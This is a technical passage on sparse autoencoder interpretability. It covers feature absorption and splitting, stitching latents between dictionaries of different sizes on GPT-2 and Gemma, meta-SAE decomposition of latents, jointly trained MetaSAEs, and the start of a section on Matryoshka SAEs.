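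Absorption removes the instability by turning the general latent into one for "dogs other than labradors". The "labrador" latent now fires when that latent is off. If the "labrador" latent fires on 1% of inputs, always with the same strength, its rescaled strength ranges from −1 to 99, which allows any angle between the two directions. Giving every breed its own latent works similarly, because the breeds exclude one another. Dorrell therefore describes absorption as a form of splitting in which one category is "none of the others".

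Independent features usually satisfy the condition. If many inputs contain no coloured shape, separate latents for "blue" and "square" can be stable, since either can be on or off whatever the other does. Fusing them still lowers the loss, but it requires additional latents, and the condition covers only small changes to the existing ones. Composition therefore depends more on spare capacity than absorption does. Dorrell shows that with no limit on the number of latents, splitting can continue until each input has its own latent.

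A related condition applies when a concept has no latent. If a dictionary has a latent for "dog" but none for "labrador", the best "dog" direction includes some of the labrador direction. This resembles feature hedging, in which a small dictionary mixes correlated features.

### Testing the condition on GPT-2

Dorrell checked the condition on an SAE trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. About 3,700 latents were active often enough to test, which gives some 14 million ordered pairs. No pair violated the condition on OpenWebText, and neither did any sampled group of up to 100 latents.

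When Dorrell applied the same SAE to less familiar data, violations appeared on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, though still not on English Wikipedia. Applying the SAE to other layers of GPT-2 also produced violations, with more of them in layers further from layer 8.

Many of these violations were new hierarchies. For example, one latent responds to French loan words in English text. On French Wikipedia, it fires so widely that it is active whenever a latent for words like "as" and "like" is. On code, a latent for stray spaces responds to indentation in general, and it is active whenever a second latent responds to nested indentation. In ordinary web text, the second latent responds to islands and beaches, so this hierarchy exists only in the unfamiliar data.

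These failures show that the condition is not trivial, since the same latents satisfy it on one kind of text and violate it on another. But the pairwise test is fairly easy to pass. A rarely active latent usually passes if it fires strongly on a single input where the broader latent is off, so two latents could be nested on almost every input and still pass.

The condition is also necessary but not sufficient, so latents can satisfy it without being the best ones or matching the network's features. In one of Chanin and colleagues' toy experiments, the child feature sometimes occurred without its parent. A clean latent for each feature would have passed the pairwise test, yet the SAE learned a partly absorbed pair.

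In real SAEs, the encoder cannot freely choose the best strengths for each input, and many SAEs use TopK or other rules instead of the L1 penalty that Dorrell analyses. Setting L0 badly can also distort latents in ways these arguments do not cover.

### What a split reveals about the network

In the punctuation example and in Chanin and colleagues' toy experiments, the general feature exists by construction, yet training removes its latent or stops that latent from firing on some cases. So a network may still have a general representation of base64 even when a larger dictionary replaces a base64 latent with three narrower ones. Dorrell draws the same conclusion about hierarchies in general. The first-letter experiment is an example from a real model, which used the same S direction for "short" as for other words, although the SAE assigned it to different latents.

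A split does not show that the network has a hierarchy either. One network might represent dogs in general with direction p and add c for labradors, so that its activations are p + c for labradors and p for other dogs. Another network might have no general "dog" feature, only one feature for labradors, with direction p + c, and one for other dogs, with direction p. Both networks produce the same activations, so an SAE trained on them would learn the same latents. This is the commenters' objection to the toy experiment with the cross, applied to a hierarchy.

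The uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues holds only if the inputs contain a rich enough range of combinations. In this example, a dictionary of p and c and a dictionary of p and p + c both reconstruct every input exactly, with the same number of latents and never more than two active. Data in which labradors never occur without "dog" must therefore fall outside the theorem's assumptions.

We need evidence about how later layers use the activations to decide between the two networks. If those layers respond to p the same way for labradors and for other dogs, that supports a general "dog" feature. Chanin and colleagues got this kind of evidence for "short" by removing the S direction from its latent and measuring the effect on the network's answer.

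## Exchanging latents between small and large dictionaries

A larger dictionary can lower its training loss by capturing information that a smaller one lacks, or by rearranging information that the smaller one already has, for example by combining "blue" and "square" into one latent. Leask and colleagues developed SAE stitching to distinguish these cases. They move latents from one trained SAE into another and measure how the reconstruction error changes.

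This requires no retraining, because an SAE's reconstruction is a sum with one term for each active latent. Terms from two SAEs can go into the same sum if both SAEs describe the same layer's activations. If L₀ is the set of latents taken from one SAE and L₁ the set taken from the other, the stitched reconstruction is

x̂ = αc₀ + (1 − α)c₁ + Σ_{i in L₀} f₀ᵢd₀ᵢ + Σ_{j in L₁} f₁ⱼd₁ⱼ

The subscripts 0 and 1 mark which SAE each strength, direction and offset comes from, and α is the share of latents that come from L₀. The weighting of the offsets hardly matters, because SAEs trained on the same activations learn almost identical offsets.

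Leask and colleagues applied the method to their eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, which range from 768 to 98,304 latents. They trained all eight on 300 million tokens of web text with the same sparsity penalty. To check that the results held beyond GPT-2, they also stitched two Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

### Adding latents one at a time

Let r = x − x̂ be the part of an activation that the small dictionary fails to reconstruct. Adding a latent with strength f and a decoder direction d of length 1 changes the squared error by

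f² − 2f(r·d)

The error therefore falls on average only if the small dictionary was missing more than half of what the new latent contributes. If it already supplies the whole contribution, the new latent adds it a second time and the error rises.

The "make sure" latent in the 1,536-latent dictionary does supply something missing. In the first account of the method, Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, list the closest latents in the 768-latent dictionary. One responds to words like "suggest" and "note", another to "surely" and "no doubt", and a third to "protect" and "security". None of them is a plausible substitute. The errors of the two dictionaries point the same way:

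| Dictionary | Error when the "make sure" latent is silent | Error when it fires |
|---|---|---|
| 768 latents | 2.703 | 3.292 |
| 1,536 latents | 2.225 | 2.518 |

The smaller dictionary is worse in both cases, but its disadvantage grows from 0.48 to 0.77 when the latent fires.

Bussmann and Leask added each of the 1,536 latents to the smaller dictionary separately. The effect depended strongly on the latent's highest cosine similarity with any latent already there. Leask and colleagues therefore use that similarity to sort latents, which is much cheaper than testing every possible combination. A latent with direction d is novel if

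max cos(d, eⱼ) < θ

where the maximum is over all decoder directions eⱼ in the smaller dictionary. Otherwise it is a reconstruction latent. For GPT-2 they set θ to 0.7, which gives these counts:

| Type of latent | Lower the error when added | Raise the error when added |
|---|---|---|
| Novel (657) | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction (879) | 281 | 598 |

By this count, 43% of the larger dictionary's latents are novel, although Bussmann and colleagues later summarised the result as one-third. The threshold predicts well which latents will lower the error, but less well which will not, since almost a third of the reconstruction latents also lower it. Classifying latents by their effect on the error instead would make 909 of them novel.

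Adding all 657 novel latents at once reduces the error of the 768-latent dictionary by almost 10%, but it also makes the description less sparse. Bussmann and Leask report an L0 of 53 for the combined dictionary of 1,425 latents after retraining its decoder, while the original dictionaries have L0s of 35 and 40. Some of the improvement may come from using more latents per input, but that can't be the whole explanation, because most reconstruction latents made the error worse when added.

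"Frankenstein" SAEs extend this idea by combining novel latents from dictionaries of several sizes. One with 40,214 latents had a lower error than the ordinary SAE with 98,304. The comparison is again uneven, since a Frankenstein SAE with 10,485 latents already had an L0 of about 110, against 44 for an ordinary SAE of similar size.

Two SAEs could also differ for reasons unrelated to size. When Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 SAEs of equal size, 94% of latents had a counterpart above the threshold, so differences between training runs probably explain few of the novel latents here. But Paulo and Belrose (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that SAEs with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of them when the random starting point changed.

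### Swapping groups of latents

A reconstruction latent usually has to replace latents in the smaller dictionary. To decide which ones, Leask and colleagues draw a bipartite graph that connects a latent in the small dictionary to one in the large dictionary if their cosine similarity exceeds the threshold. They then swap each connected group as a unit, replacing all its latents from the smaller dictionary with all those from the larger one.

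The earlier example of colours and shapes shows why whole groups of latents have to be swapped together. A "blue square" latent has a cosine of 0.71 with both "blue" and "square", just enough to connect it to each. "Blue" also connects to "blue circle", "square" connects to "red square", and so on, until all six separate latents and all nine fused ones form a single group. Replacing "blue" alone would leave a dictionary in which "square" and "blue square" both represent the square.

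The weekday latents are a real group with a clearer hierarchy. Bussmann and Leask found one weekday latent in the 768-latent dictionary and latents for individual days in the 49,152-latent dictionary. The weekday latent's direction seemed close to the average of the individual days' directions.

To move from one dictionary size to the next, Leask and colleagues first added the novel latents one by one, which raised L0. They then swapped the groups of reconstruction latents, which lowered L0 on average. They repeated this through five sizes, from 768 to 12,288 latents, and used the same procedure to move from the smaller Gemma dictionary to the larger one.

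Their accounts of how swaps affect the error seem to conflict. In the main text and the caption describing the route between sizes, they write that both steps improve reconstruction on average. In the appendix, they write in the caption to a plot of individual swaps that swapping generally increases the error. Bussmann and Leask likewise report that most swaps raise it. In the abstract of a workshop version, *Stitching Sparse Autoencoders of Different Sizes*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2024) describe the error as "monotonically decreasing" along the route.

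The published errors imply that the swaps reduce error overall for the smallest pair of dictionaries. Adding the novel latents lowers the error from 2.72 to about 2.46, and the complete 1,536-latent dictionary has an error of 2.22. If the sequence of additions and swaps ends at that dictionary, the swaps account for the remaining drop of about 0.24, nearly half of the total improvement.

Most individual swaps could still raise the error if a few lower it a lot, and the appendix plot leaves out outliers. The order of the swaps may also matter, because a group from the larger dictionary may work badly with the smaller dictionary's latents but well once the latents it was trained with are present. Leask and colleagues do not say which explanation is right. A decrease in error at every swap would be hard to reconcile with the appendix unless the order matters a great deal.

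Reconstruction latents contain both information that the small dictionary already has and information that it lacks. In the punctuation example, one general latent leaves a squared error of 0.67. The specific latent for commas has a cosine of 0.82 with the general one, so it counts as a reconstruction latent. Adding the comma latent alone raises the error on commas to 1.33, because the shared "punctuation" direction now appears twice. But replacing the general latent with all three specific ones reduces the error to zero, because they also contain the information that the general latent lacks.

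Swapping the colour and shape group, by contrast, reduces the number of active latents by one without changing the error. Swaps can therefore add detail, reduce the number of active latents, or do both, and the 0.7 threshold does not distinguish between these effects.

The cosine similarity threshold could also label a latent as novel when it contains nothing new. A latent that combines two perpendicular concepts always has a cosine similarity of at least 0.71 with one of them, but a latent that combines three in equal parts has a similarity of only 0.58 with each. If the smaller dictionary already represented all three well, adding the combined latent would raise the error. Only 29 of the 657 novel latents raised the error, which suggests such cases are uncommon between these two dictionaries.

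### What novel latents show about completeness

A dictionary is incomplete if a larger one captures information that it lacks. By that standard, the experiments give good evidence that the 768-latent dictionary is incomplete. This conclusion does not depend much on the threshold, because adding latents from the larger dictionary reduces the error regardless of how they are labelled.

These comparisons do not show that every dictionary is incomplete. A latent is "novel" only relative to a particular smaller dictionary, so each comparison can show only that the smaller of the two is missing latents. To show with this method that the 98,304-latent dictionary is incomplete, Leask and colleagues would have needed to train a larger one, which they did not do. Even if a complete dictionary existed, smaller ones would lack some of its latents, so novel latents are expected at small sizes.

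*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) trained SAEs with between 50 and 10,000 latents on artificial data generated from 500, 1,000 or 5,000 known features, so the set of features was complete by construction. SAEs with far fewer latents than features scored poorly on how consistently they represented pairs of features, but scores improved sharply once the two numbers were comparable. Stitching latents into one of the smallest SAEs would presumably reveal many novel ones, even though the set of features is finite.

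The GPT-2 errors do not show whether the same is true there. The first doubling of the dictionary reduces the error by 0.50 and the last by 0.07. The shrinking gains could mean that few features are left to find, or that the remaining features are rare and each contributes little to the average error. Leask and colleagues' broader conclusion, that no single width gives a complete and atomic dictionary, also relies on their experiments with meta-SAEs, which decompose latents from large dictionaries.

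### When two latents count as the same

Whether a latent counts as novel or as a reconstruction latent depends on how similar two decoder directions must be to match. Bussmann and Leask describe their cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 for GPT-2 as somewhat arbitrary, though it is near the point where adding a latent starts to worsen reconstruction instead of improving it. For the Gemma SAEs, that point was about 0.4, so two latents with a similarity of 0.5 would match in Gemma but not in GPT-2.

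*Llama Scope* (2024), which introduced a collection of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, also notes the lack of a principled threshold but provides a baseline. Among 131,072 random directions in the model's 4,096-dimensional activation space, the highest cosine similarity between any two was 0.10. Both 0.4 and 0.7 are far above this, so the baseline does not help to choose between them. The collection also contains another apparent case of novelty, a latent for Brexit in the larger dictionary whose closest match in the smaller ones responds to historical movements in general.

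A different threshold would not help when decoder directions and activations disagree completely. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that this can happen with two simple constructions:

- **Same direction, no shared inputs.** Every activation is zg, where g is a fixed direction and z varies. One latent fires with strength z when z is at most 2, and the other does so when z is above 2. Both have direction g, so their decoder cosine is 1, but they never fire together.
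- **Same inputs, perpendicular directions.** Every activation is z(g₁ + g₂), where g₁ and g₂ are perpendicular. One latent has direction g₁, the other has direction g₂, and both always fire with strength z. Their activations match perfectly and their decoder cosine is 0.

The proof allows any pattern of strengths, but a ReLU encoder could not produce the first construction exactly, because a latent whose strength rises with z would not switch off when z passes 2.

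A less extreme disagreement does occur in trained SAEs. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes latents in a TopK SAE whose decoder directions match a target feature but which almost never fire for it, because other latents have larger activations and fill the k places. Comparing decoder directions would count the feature as found.

Among close matches, decoder cosine and activation correlation usually agree. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, matched latents between SAEs of the same size for the small language model Pythia-70m, requiring a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. In the two sparser settings, the activations of matched latents had a median correlation of 0.90. For the second-best matches, the median was at most 0.03. This supports using decoder cosine as a shortcut for finding near copies,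 but dictionaries of different sizes also contain splits, where a broad latent and a narrow one should fire on different sets of inputs.

Other definitions of a match use more information. Paulo and Belrose pair every latent in one SAE with a single latent in the other, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They count a pair as shared only if both pairings agree and both cosines are at least 0.7. This is stricter, but a one-to-one pairing cannot represent a latent that has split into three. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, compare the sets of activations on which two latents fire, giving more weight to activations where they fire strongly. They designed this method mainly for latents from different layers, whose decoder directions are not directly comparable.

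Suvorikova and colleagues show that two latents with very similar directions can still affect the network's output differently. Suppose two latents point along u + 0.1v and u − 0.1v, where u and v are perpendicular unit vectors. Their cosine similarity is 0.98. If the later layers respond to v but not to u, the two latents push the output in opposite directions. Swapping one for the other could then change the network's output while barely changing the reconstruction.

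### Dividing one latent among several counterparts

Suvorikova and colleagues propose calculating how much of one latent corresponds to another, rather than only whether the two match. They use optimal transport, a method for turning one distribution into another with the least total movement.

Each latent receives a weight, its share of the total activation energy (the average of f²) in its dictionary. A transport plan distributes every latent's weight among the latents of the other dictionary, and each of those must receive exactly its own weight. Moving one unit of weight from latent j to latent k costs

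2(1 − ρⱼₖ)

where ρⱼₖ is the cosine similarity of their activations. The cost is 0 if the two always fire in proportion and 2 if they never fire together. The chosen plan minimises the total cost plus a penalty that favours spreading the weight out.

In their model of a split, one dictionary has a broad latent that fires with strength z, and the other has several narrow latents with the same decoder direction. The narrow latents divide the broad latent's inputs among them, and each fires with strength z on its own part. A narrow latent that accounts for a share s of the broad latent's energy has an activation similarity of √s with the broad latent and receives a share s of its weight.

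For illustration, suppose that the base64 latent divides in this way and that its three successors account for 60%, 30% and 10% of its energy:

| Narrow latent | Decoder cosine | Activation similarity | Share of the broad latent's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 1 | 0.77 | 60% |
| Digits | 1 | 0.55 | 30% |
| Encoded text | 1 | 0.32 | 10% |

A threshold of 0.7 on decoder cosine similarity would match all three narrow latents to the broad one, while the same threshold on activation similarity would match only the latent for letters. The transport plan divides the whole broad latent among the three narrow latents, assigning each a share.

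The model helps interpret a transport plan, but it does not show that the method can detect splits. The comparison includes only one broad latent, so every permissible plan divides its weight in the same shares. In a full dictionary, other latents could receive some of that weight. The model also does not capture why splitting lowers the error. Its narrow latents all keep the broad latent's direction, so the reconstruction does not change. Real narrow latents can point in slightly different directions and capture differences between their inputs.

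Suvorikova and colleagues give an example from two SAEs with 64 latents each, trained from different starting points on a tiny model of children's stories. One latent in each SAE responds most strongly to "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, the plan sends 98.75% of the first latent's weight to the second, but the second receives only 54.76% of its weight from the first. The first latent therefore corresponds almost entirely to part of the second, an asymmetry that a single cosine cannot show.

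Their experiments compare only SAEs of equal size, so they don't yet show how latents divide between, say, the 768-latent and 1,536-latent dictionaries for GPT-2. Novel latents would also look different under this method, because every latent must receive its full weight. The "make sure" latent would have to take its weight from latents that fire on other things, so its novelty would appear as a high transport cost.

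## Decomposing the latents themselves with a second autoencoder

Stitching can show that a small dictionary lacks latents, but it provides little evidence about whether the latents in a large one are atomic. If sparsity pressure has fused concepts, the decoder directions of the fused latents should share components. For example, latents for blue squares and blue circles would share a "blue" component. A method that searches for shared components should be able to decompose such latents.

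In the forum post *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues (2024) decomposed an SAE's latents by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on their decoder directions. Leask and colleagues, largely the same group, later used this experiment as their main evidence that SAE latents are not atomic.

### How a meta-SAE works

A decoder direction is a vector in the same space as the activations, so an SAE can take it as input. The meta-SAE approximates the direction dᵢ of each latent as

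dᵢ ≈ gᵢ₁m₁ + gᵢ₂m₂ + … + gᵢₙmₙ + c

Here m₁ to mₙ are the directions of the meta-latents, c is a learned offset, and the strengths g are mostly zero. The training data consist of one vector per latent and no text, so a latent that fires once in a million tokens counts as much as one that fires in every sentence.

The meta-SAE has to be smaller than the original SAE. In the dictionary with nine latents for coloured shapes, six meta-latents can reconstruct all nine directions exactly. There is one meta-latent for each colour and one for each shape, and two are active for each direction. Nine meta-latents could instead copy the nine directions, with one active for each, without decomposing any of them.

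Leask and colleagues trained their meta-SAE on the decoder directions of the 49,152-latent dictionary, which belongs to the GPT-2 small family used in the stitching experiments. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents, about one for every 21 latents, and used BatchTopK with an average of four active meta-latents per latent. Because 49,152 examples is a tiny training set, they went through it 2,000 times. The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance of the decoder directions.

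Unrelated directions would not compress nearly as well. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the best four of 2,304 random meta-latents would capture only about 5% of a random direction's squared length. Training the meta-latents would raise that figure somewhat, but nowhere near 55%. The latents' directions therefore share a lot of structure, and the dispute is over how to interpret it.

### Einstein, rugby and Android

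The best-known example is a latent that fires on references to Albert Einstein. The published decompositions of this latent and two others are:

| Latent | Meta-latents |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | science and scientists (0.31), prominent figures (0.30), space and astronomy (0.25), German names and words (0.21), electricity and energy (0.20), words starting with a capital E (0.19) |
| Rugby | sports activities, words starting with R, Ireland, sports leagues, activities and processes |
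| Android operating system | mobile phones, operating systems, Californian cities |

The numbers are the strengths of the meta-latents. Most of the parts fit, but they are coarse. For example, Einstein worked on relativity and quantum mechanics more than on electricity, and Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues point out that those fields are rarer concepts. The spelling parts look like the absorption that Chanin and colleagues found in Gemma. "Californian cities" is odder, and may reflect where the technology industry is based.

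Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues call their examples slightly cherry-picked, and others are less clear. A latent for democratic principles and social equality decomposes into meta-latents for cultural identity and politics, regulation, personal development, and "conjunctions of phrases related to emotions". The most frequently used meta-latent is active on 2% of the latents (nearly a thousand) and has no clear meaning. It may be an average direction that compensates for what the other meta-latents miss.

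Leask and colleagues also tested the decompositions of 1,000 latents using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The model first described SAE latents based on text that activates them. It then described each meta-latent based on what the latents that use it have in common. Finally, it was given the descriptions of one latent's meta-latents and had to pick that latent out of five, the other four chosen at random. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

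This test is easier than it sounds, because a description like "sports leagues" is enough to pick out rugby from four random alternatives, though it would not separate rugby from football. The descriptions also give away some of the answer, since the judge wrote each one from a set of latents that included the one it later had to identify. The result is good evidence that meta-latents are related in meaning to the latents that use them, but weaker evidence that they are the latents' components.

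### Splitting by adding parts

Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues also ran a variant of the experiment that connects the decompositions to feature splitting. They trained a single meta-SAE on the decoder directions of all eight GPT-2 dictionaries, then followed latents from one dictionary size to the next.

In the dictionary with 24,576 latents, a latent for the word "talk" uses a single meta-latent, for talking and speaking. At 49,152 latents, seven latents replace it. All of those that the researchers list keep the "talking" meta-latent, and most add others:

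- The latent for "talk" as a noun adds one for verbs used as nouns and one for conversations and interviews.
- The latent for "talk" at the start of a sentence adds one for imperatives.
- The latent for phrases like "let's talk about" adds one for "let's" and "I want to" and one for introducing a topic.
- The latent for "talking" in "talking point" adds one for participles used as adjectives and, less plausibly, one for profanity.

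We would expect this if the larger dictionary had fused "talk" with features of grammar and context. But the researchers give a more mundane reason why the broad latent might have its own meta-latent. A latent that persists across dictionary sizes appears several times in the pooled training data, so the meta-SAE benefits more from representing it directly. That could also explain why latents from smaller dictionaries use fewer meta-latents on average.

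### Meta-latents resemble ordinary latents

If the meta-latents are parts that the large dictionary has combined, a small SAE trained directly on the activations might find them too, and to a considerable extent it does. Many meta-latents have no counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7 in the 49,152-latent dictionary, but often have one in the 3,072-latent dictionary.

Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues tested whether the matches were close enough to substitute for the meta-latents. They replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar decoder direction from four ordinary SAEs, which had between 768 and 6,144 latents, and retrained the encoder to use the new directions. The meta-SAE then reconstructed the large dictionary only slightly worse than before. Leask and colleagues conclude that the latents of larger SAEs are composed of latents from smaller ones.

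The same pattern appears without a meta-SAE when the Einstein latent is compared directly with other latents. The 3,072-latent dictionary has latents for science, prominent figures, Germany and astronomy, each with a cosine similarity of 0.30 to 0.39 to the Einstein latent. In the large dictionary, the closest latents include one for Edison, at 0.47. Because the Edison latent represents another person rather than a component of Einstein, similarity alone does not identify components.

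However, the two kinds of dictionary group latents differently. The researchers linked two latents in the large dictionary if they shared a meta-latent, then made a second set of links between latents that were close to the same latent in the 3,072-latent dictionary. With the cutoff for closeness set so that both sets had the same number of links, only 28.92% of the links were the same.

A commenter on the post noted that an ordinary SAE is trained on common concepts more often than rare ones, while a meta-SAE is trained on every decoder direction equally often. The commenter suggested that a meta-SAE should therefore have coarser entries for common concepts and finer entries for rare ones than an ordinary SAE has. One of the researchers found this plausible and added that concepts that split a lot are also more useful to a meta-SAE, because they help to reconstruct many latents.

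### What the leftover variance might contain

The meta-latents leave nearly half of the variance unexplained, and the unexplained share may be larger for Einstein. If the six meta-latents were perpendicular and had the best-fitting strengths, they would account for about 37% of the squared length of the Einstein direction, though overlaps between them could change this figure. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues write that "Einstein is greater than the sum of his meta-latents". The remainder might be unique to Einstein or might itself decompose.

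Absorption would produce a remainder of about this size. In the toy model of absorption, the "short" latent ends up as an equal mix of the "starts with S" feature and a feature for the word itself. A meta-latent for "starts with S" would account for half of the latent's squared length and leave the other half as a remainder. The latent is not atomic, since it includes the parent feature, but the network does have a separate feature for the word, which the decomposition misses. Einstein could be a similar case, in which the network has a feature for the man and the SAE has folded "scientist" and "German" into its latent. The experiment would then show that the latent is a mixture, but not that the network's concept of Einstein is only a list of attributes.

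Explaining half the variance also doesn't guarantee that the meta-SAE found the right parts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs trained on artificial data explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. Those were ordinary SAEs, but a meta-SAE has the same kind of objective.

### Would a correct dictionary also decompose?

Another commenter doubted that a lossy decomposition shows anything wrong with the original dictionary. They argued that a smaller meta-SAE might decompose even an ideal SAE if some of its latents, or some of their properties, were rare enough to drop with little loss in reconstruction. One of the researchers replied that a meta-SAE would find nothing in an ideal SAE, because no structure would relate its features, but was not sure that such a dictionary was possible or even desirable.

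I think that concession matters more than it first appears to.

Bricken and colleagues had conjectured that a network's true features come in tight clusters. If a network gives labradors, poodles and beagles similar directions, a meta-SAE will find a "dog" meta-latent whether or not the network uses a general "dog" feature. One would therefore expect shared structure both in fused latents and in correct latents for related things, so finding it rules out only a dictionary of unrelated directions.

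### The parts depend on size too

The researcher also chooses the number of meta-latents. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that a meta-SAE as large as the original SAE would learn the same latents again, as in the example with nine coloured shapes. At smaller sizes, sparsity favours common combinations of parts, as it does in an ordinary SAE, so a meta-latent may itself combine several parts. They don't claim to have found the true atoms, and it would not surprise them if meta-latents were about as atomic as the latents of an ordinary SAE of the same size. They also don't expect a series of meta-SAEs, each trained on the one before, to reach a level that can't be decomposed further.

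This does not show that the original dictionary's latents are indivisible, because one can show that a latent has parts without finding its smallest parts. But it limits Leask and colleagues' wider conclusion about all widths. They ran their main decomposition on one large dictionary, so that conclusion is an extrapolation.

Bussmann and colleagues found some support for the trend in tests for the Matryoshka paper, where the latents of BatchTopK SAEs shared more structure as the dictionary grew. At the largest size, meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance for BatchTopK SAEs and 42% for Matryoshka SAEs. But compound latents are compatible with a canonical set. Peng and colleagues, who defend the existence of atomic features, give a "molecular" explanation of splitting.

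### Does the network use the parts?

Shared geometry does not show that later layers use "German" and "scientist" separately when the text mentions Einstein. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes features of the activations, which help explain their statistical structure, from features of the model, which the model uses in its computations. A meta-SAE is trained only on directions learned from activations, so its results cannot show which kind of feature it has found.

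Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues ran a limited test of the meta-latents by intervening on GPT-2 small. The 49,152-latent dictionary has one latent for Tokyo and one for Paris. When they switched the Tokyo latent off and the Paris latent on, the model placed Tokyo in France and in Europe, with French as its language and the euro as its currency. They then tried to change only some of these facts by editing the Tokyo latent's meta-latents.

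One edit removed the meta-latents for cities, names starting with T and references to Japan, and added one for features of Romance languages. French and the euro then became the more likely answers for Tokyo's language and currency, but the model still placed the city in Japan and Asia. Editing meta-latents can therefore have more selective effects than editing whole latents. However, "Japan" was only about 2.7 times as likely as "France" after the edit, compared with more than 300 times before.

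The effects were also hard to predict from the labels. The model still placed Tokyo in Japan after the edit removed the meta-latent for Japan, while adding a meta-latent for words containing "-us" made it place Tokyo in France. The researchers tried all combinations of the two cities' meta-latents and found edits that produced only four of the 15 possible sets of changes. They describe this as an informal case study and did not check how the edits affected the model's other abilities.

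*Exploring Decomposability of SAE Features* informally tested Gemma Scope latents using inputs instead of decoder directions. ChatGPT proposed five parts for each latent and wrote three phrases for each part. About 35% of the latents fired across all their proposed parts, and around a third never fired. Some failures were trivial, such as when ChatGPT described curly braces instead of typing them. A latent that combines several parts also might not fire on each part separately. For example, a "blue square" latent might not fire on a blue circle even if its decoder direction includes "blue".

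### Training latents to resist decomposition

A meta-SAE can also serve as part of the training objective. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trained an SAE and a meta-SAE together and penalised the SAE for every decoder direction that the meta-SAE could easily reconstruct. The penalty for latent i is

pᵢ = exp(−‖dᵢ − d̂ᵢ‖² / σ²)

where d̂ᵢ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of dᵢ, and σ² sets how quickly the penalty falls as the error grows. The SAE minimises

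(its usual loss) + β × (average of pᵢ over all latents)

where β sets the weight of the penalty. If σ² is 1 and the directions have length 1, a perfectly reconstructed direction has a penalty of 1. One with 45% of its squared length left over has a penalty of 0.64, and one that the meta-SAE misses entirely has a penalty of 0.37.

Training alternates between the two networks. The SAE trains for ten steps while the meta-SAE stays fixed, and the penalty pushes each decoder direction away from its current reconstruction. The meta-SAE then trains for five steps to reconstruct the new directions. This repeatedly pushes the SAE towards directions that are hard to reconstruct from a small shared set.

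Levinson's main experiment used GPT-2 large, with 20,480 latents, 1,800 meta-latents and an L0 of 64. The main measure was φ, the correlation between whether one latent fires and whether another does. Levinson averaged its absolute value over about 209 million pairs and compared the result with an SAE trained alone. With σ² at 1, the weight of the penalty made a large difference:

| Penalty weight β | Change in average co-occurrence | Change in reconstruction error |
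|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −3.8% | +3.5% |
| 0.3 | −7.5% | +9.3% |
| 1.0 | +2.8% | +19.6% |

Levinson chose a penalty weight of β = 0.3. Replacing the model's activations with this SAE's reconstructions raised the prediction loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for the SAE trained alone. At a weight of 1.0, the penalty made co-occurrence worse. Levinson suggests that a penalty this strong forces directions apart even where their similarity reflects real structure in the data.

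The 7.5% reduction may overstate the effect of joint training. The baseline is a single SAE with an average co-occurrence of 0.00227, but four other SAEs trained alone averaged about 0.00215. If the measurements are comparable, the jointly trained SAE, at about 0.00210, is only about 2% below the average of those four.

Levinson also used a "fuzzing" test of interpretability, which measures how well a judge model can use a description of a latent to distinguish real examples from ones in which random tokens replace the most strongly activating ones. Scores range from −1 to 1, and guessing scores 0. The average rose from 0.230 to 0.248, a gain of 7.6%, although only 51.6% of matched latents improved. Such scores are weak evidence of whether latents match a network's computations, because *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that SAEs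 often score similarly on trained networks and on networks with random weights. But Levinson's comparison keeps the network fixed, so the gain suggests that the latents became slightly easier to describe.

The results for the larger Gemma 2 9B are weaker. Levinson had not trained those SAEs to convergence, and the changes in co-occurrence were small and mixed. Only one setting clearly improved the fuzzing score, by 8.6% on about 1,000 latents, and it was the same setting as for GPT-2 large.

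### What "more atomic" means here

Levinson's examples are mostly words with several senses. The SAE trained alone has one latent for "too", while the jointly trained one has separate latents for "too hot" and "me too". A latent for "let" splits into three, one each for suggestions ("let's go"), transitions ("let me now turn to") and permission. In Gemma, a latent for "cookies" splits into one for food and one for web tracking.

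These latents are more atomic in the sense that each covers a single coherent concept. For Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues, however, a "red triangle" latent has one coherent meaning but is not atomic, because it decomposes into "red" and "triangle". Decomposing that latent would give broader latents, whereas Levinson's examples give narrower ones, much as ordinary feature splitting does. The narrower latents are not always easier to describe. The original "too" latent scores 0.727 on the fuzzing test, and its two replacements score 0.681 and 0.174.

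The penalty is closer to the other sense of "atomic", since it targets directions that can be rebuilt from a few parts. But it measures this against a meta-dictionary of one size, and Levinson did not test others. It also applies equally to a fused latent and to a correct latent for something closely related to other things. Levinson accepts that a latent for Einstein may be a good use of a dictionary entry even though it decomposes.

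## Nested dictionaries that keep general and specific latents together

Levinson's penalty discourages decoder directions that a few shared parts can rebuild. A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, instead makes one dictionary work at several sizes. The latents have a fixed order, and the researcher picks a series of increasing sizes. At each size, the latents up to that point have to reconstruct each activation without the later ones.

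### How the nested loss works

Let the chosen sizes be m₁ < m₂ < … < mₙ, where mₙ is the full dictionary. The first mₖ latents are called a prefix, and their reconstruction is

x̂⁽ᵏ⁾ = c + Σ_{i ≤ mₖ} fᵢdᵢ

Training minimises the sum of the errors over all prefixes:

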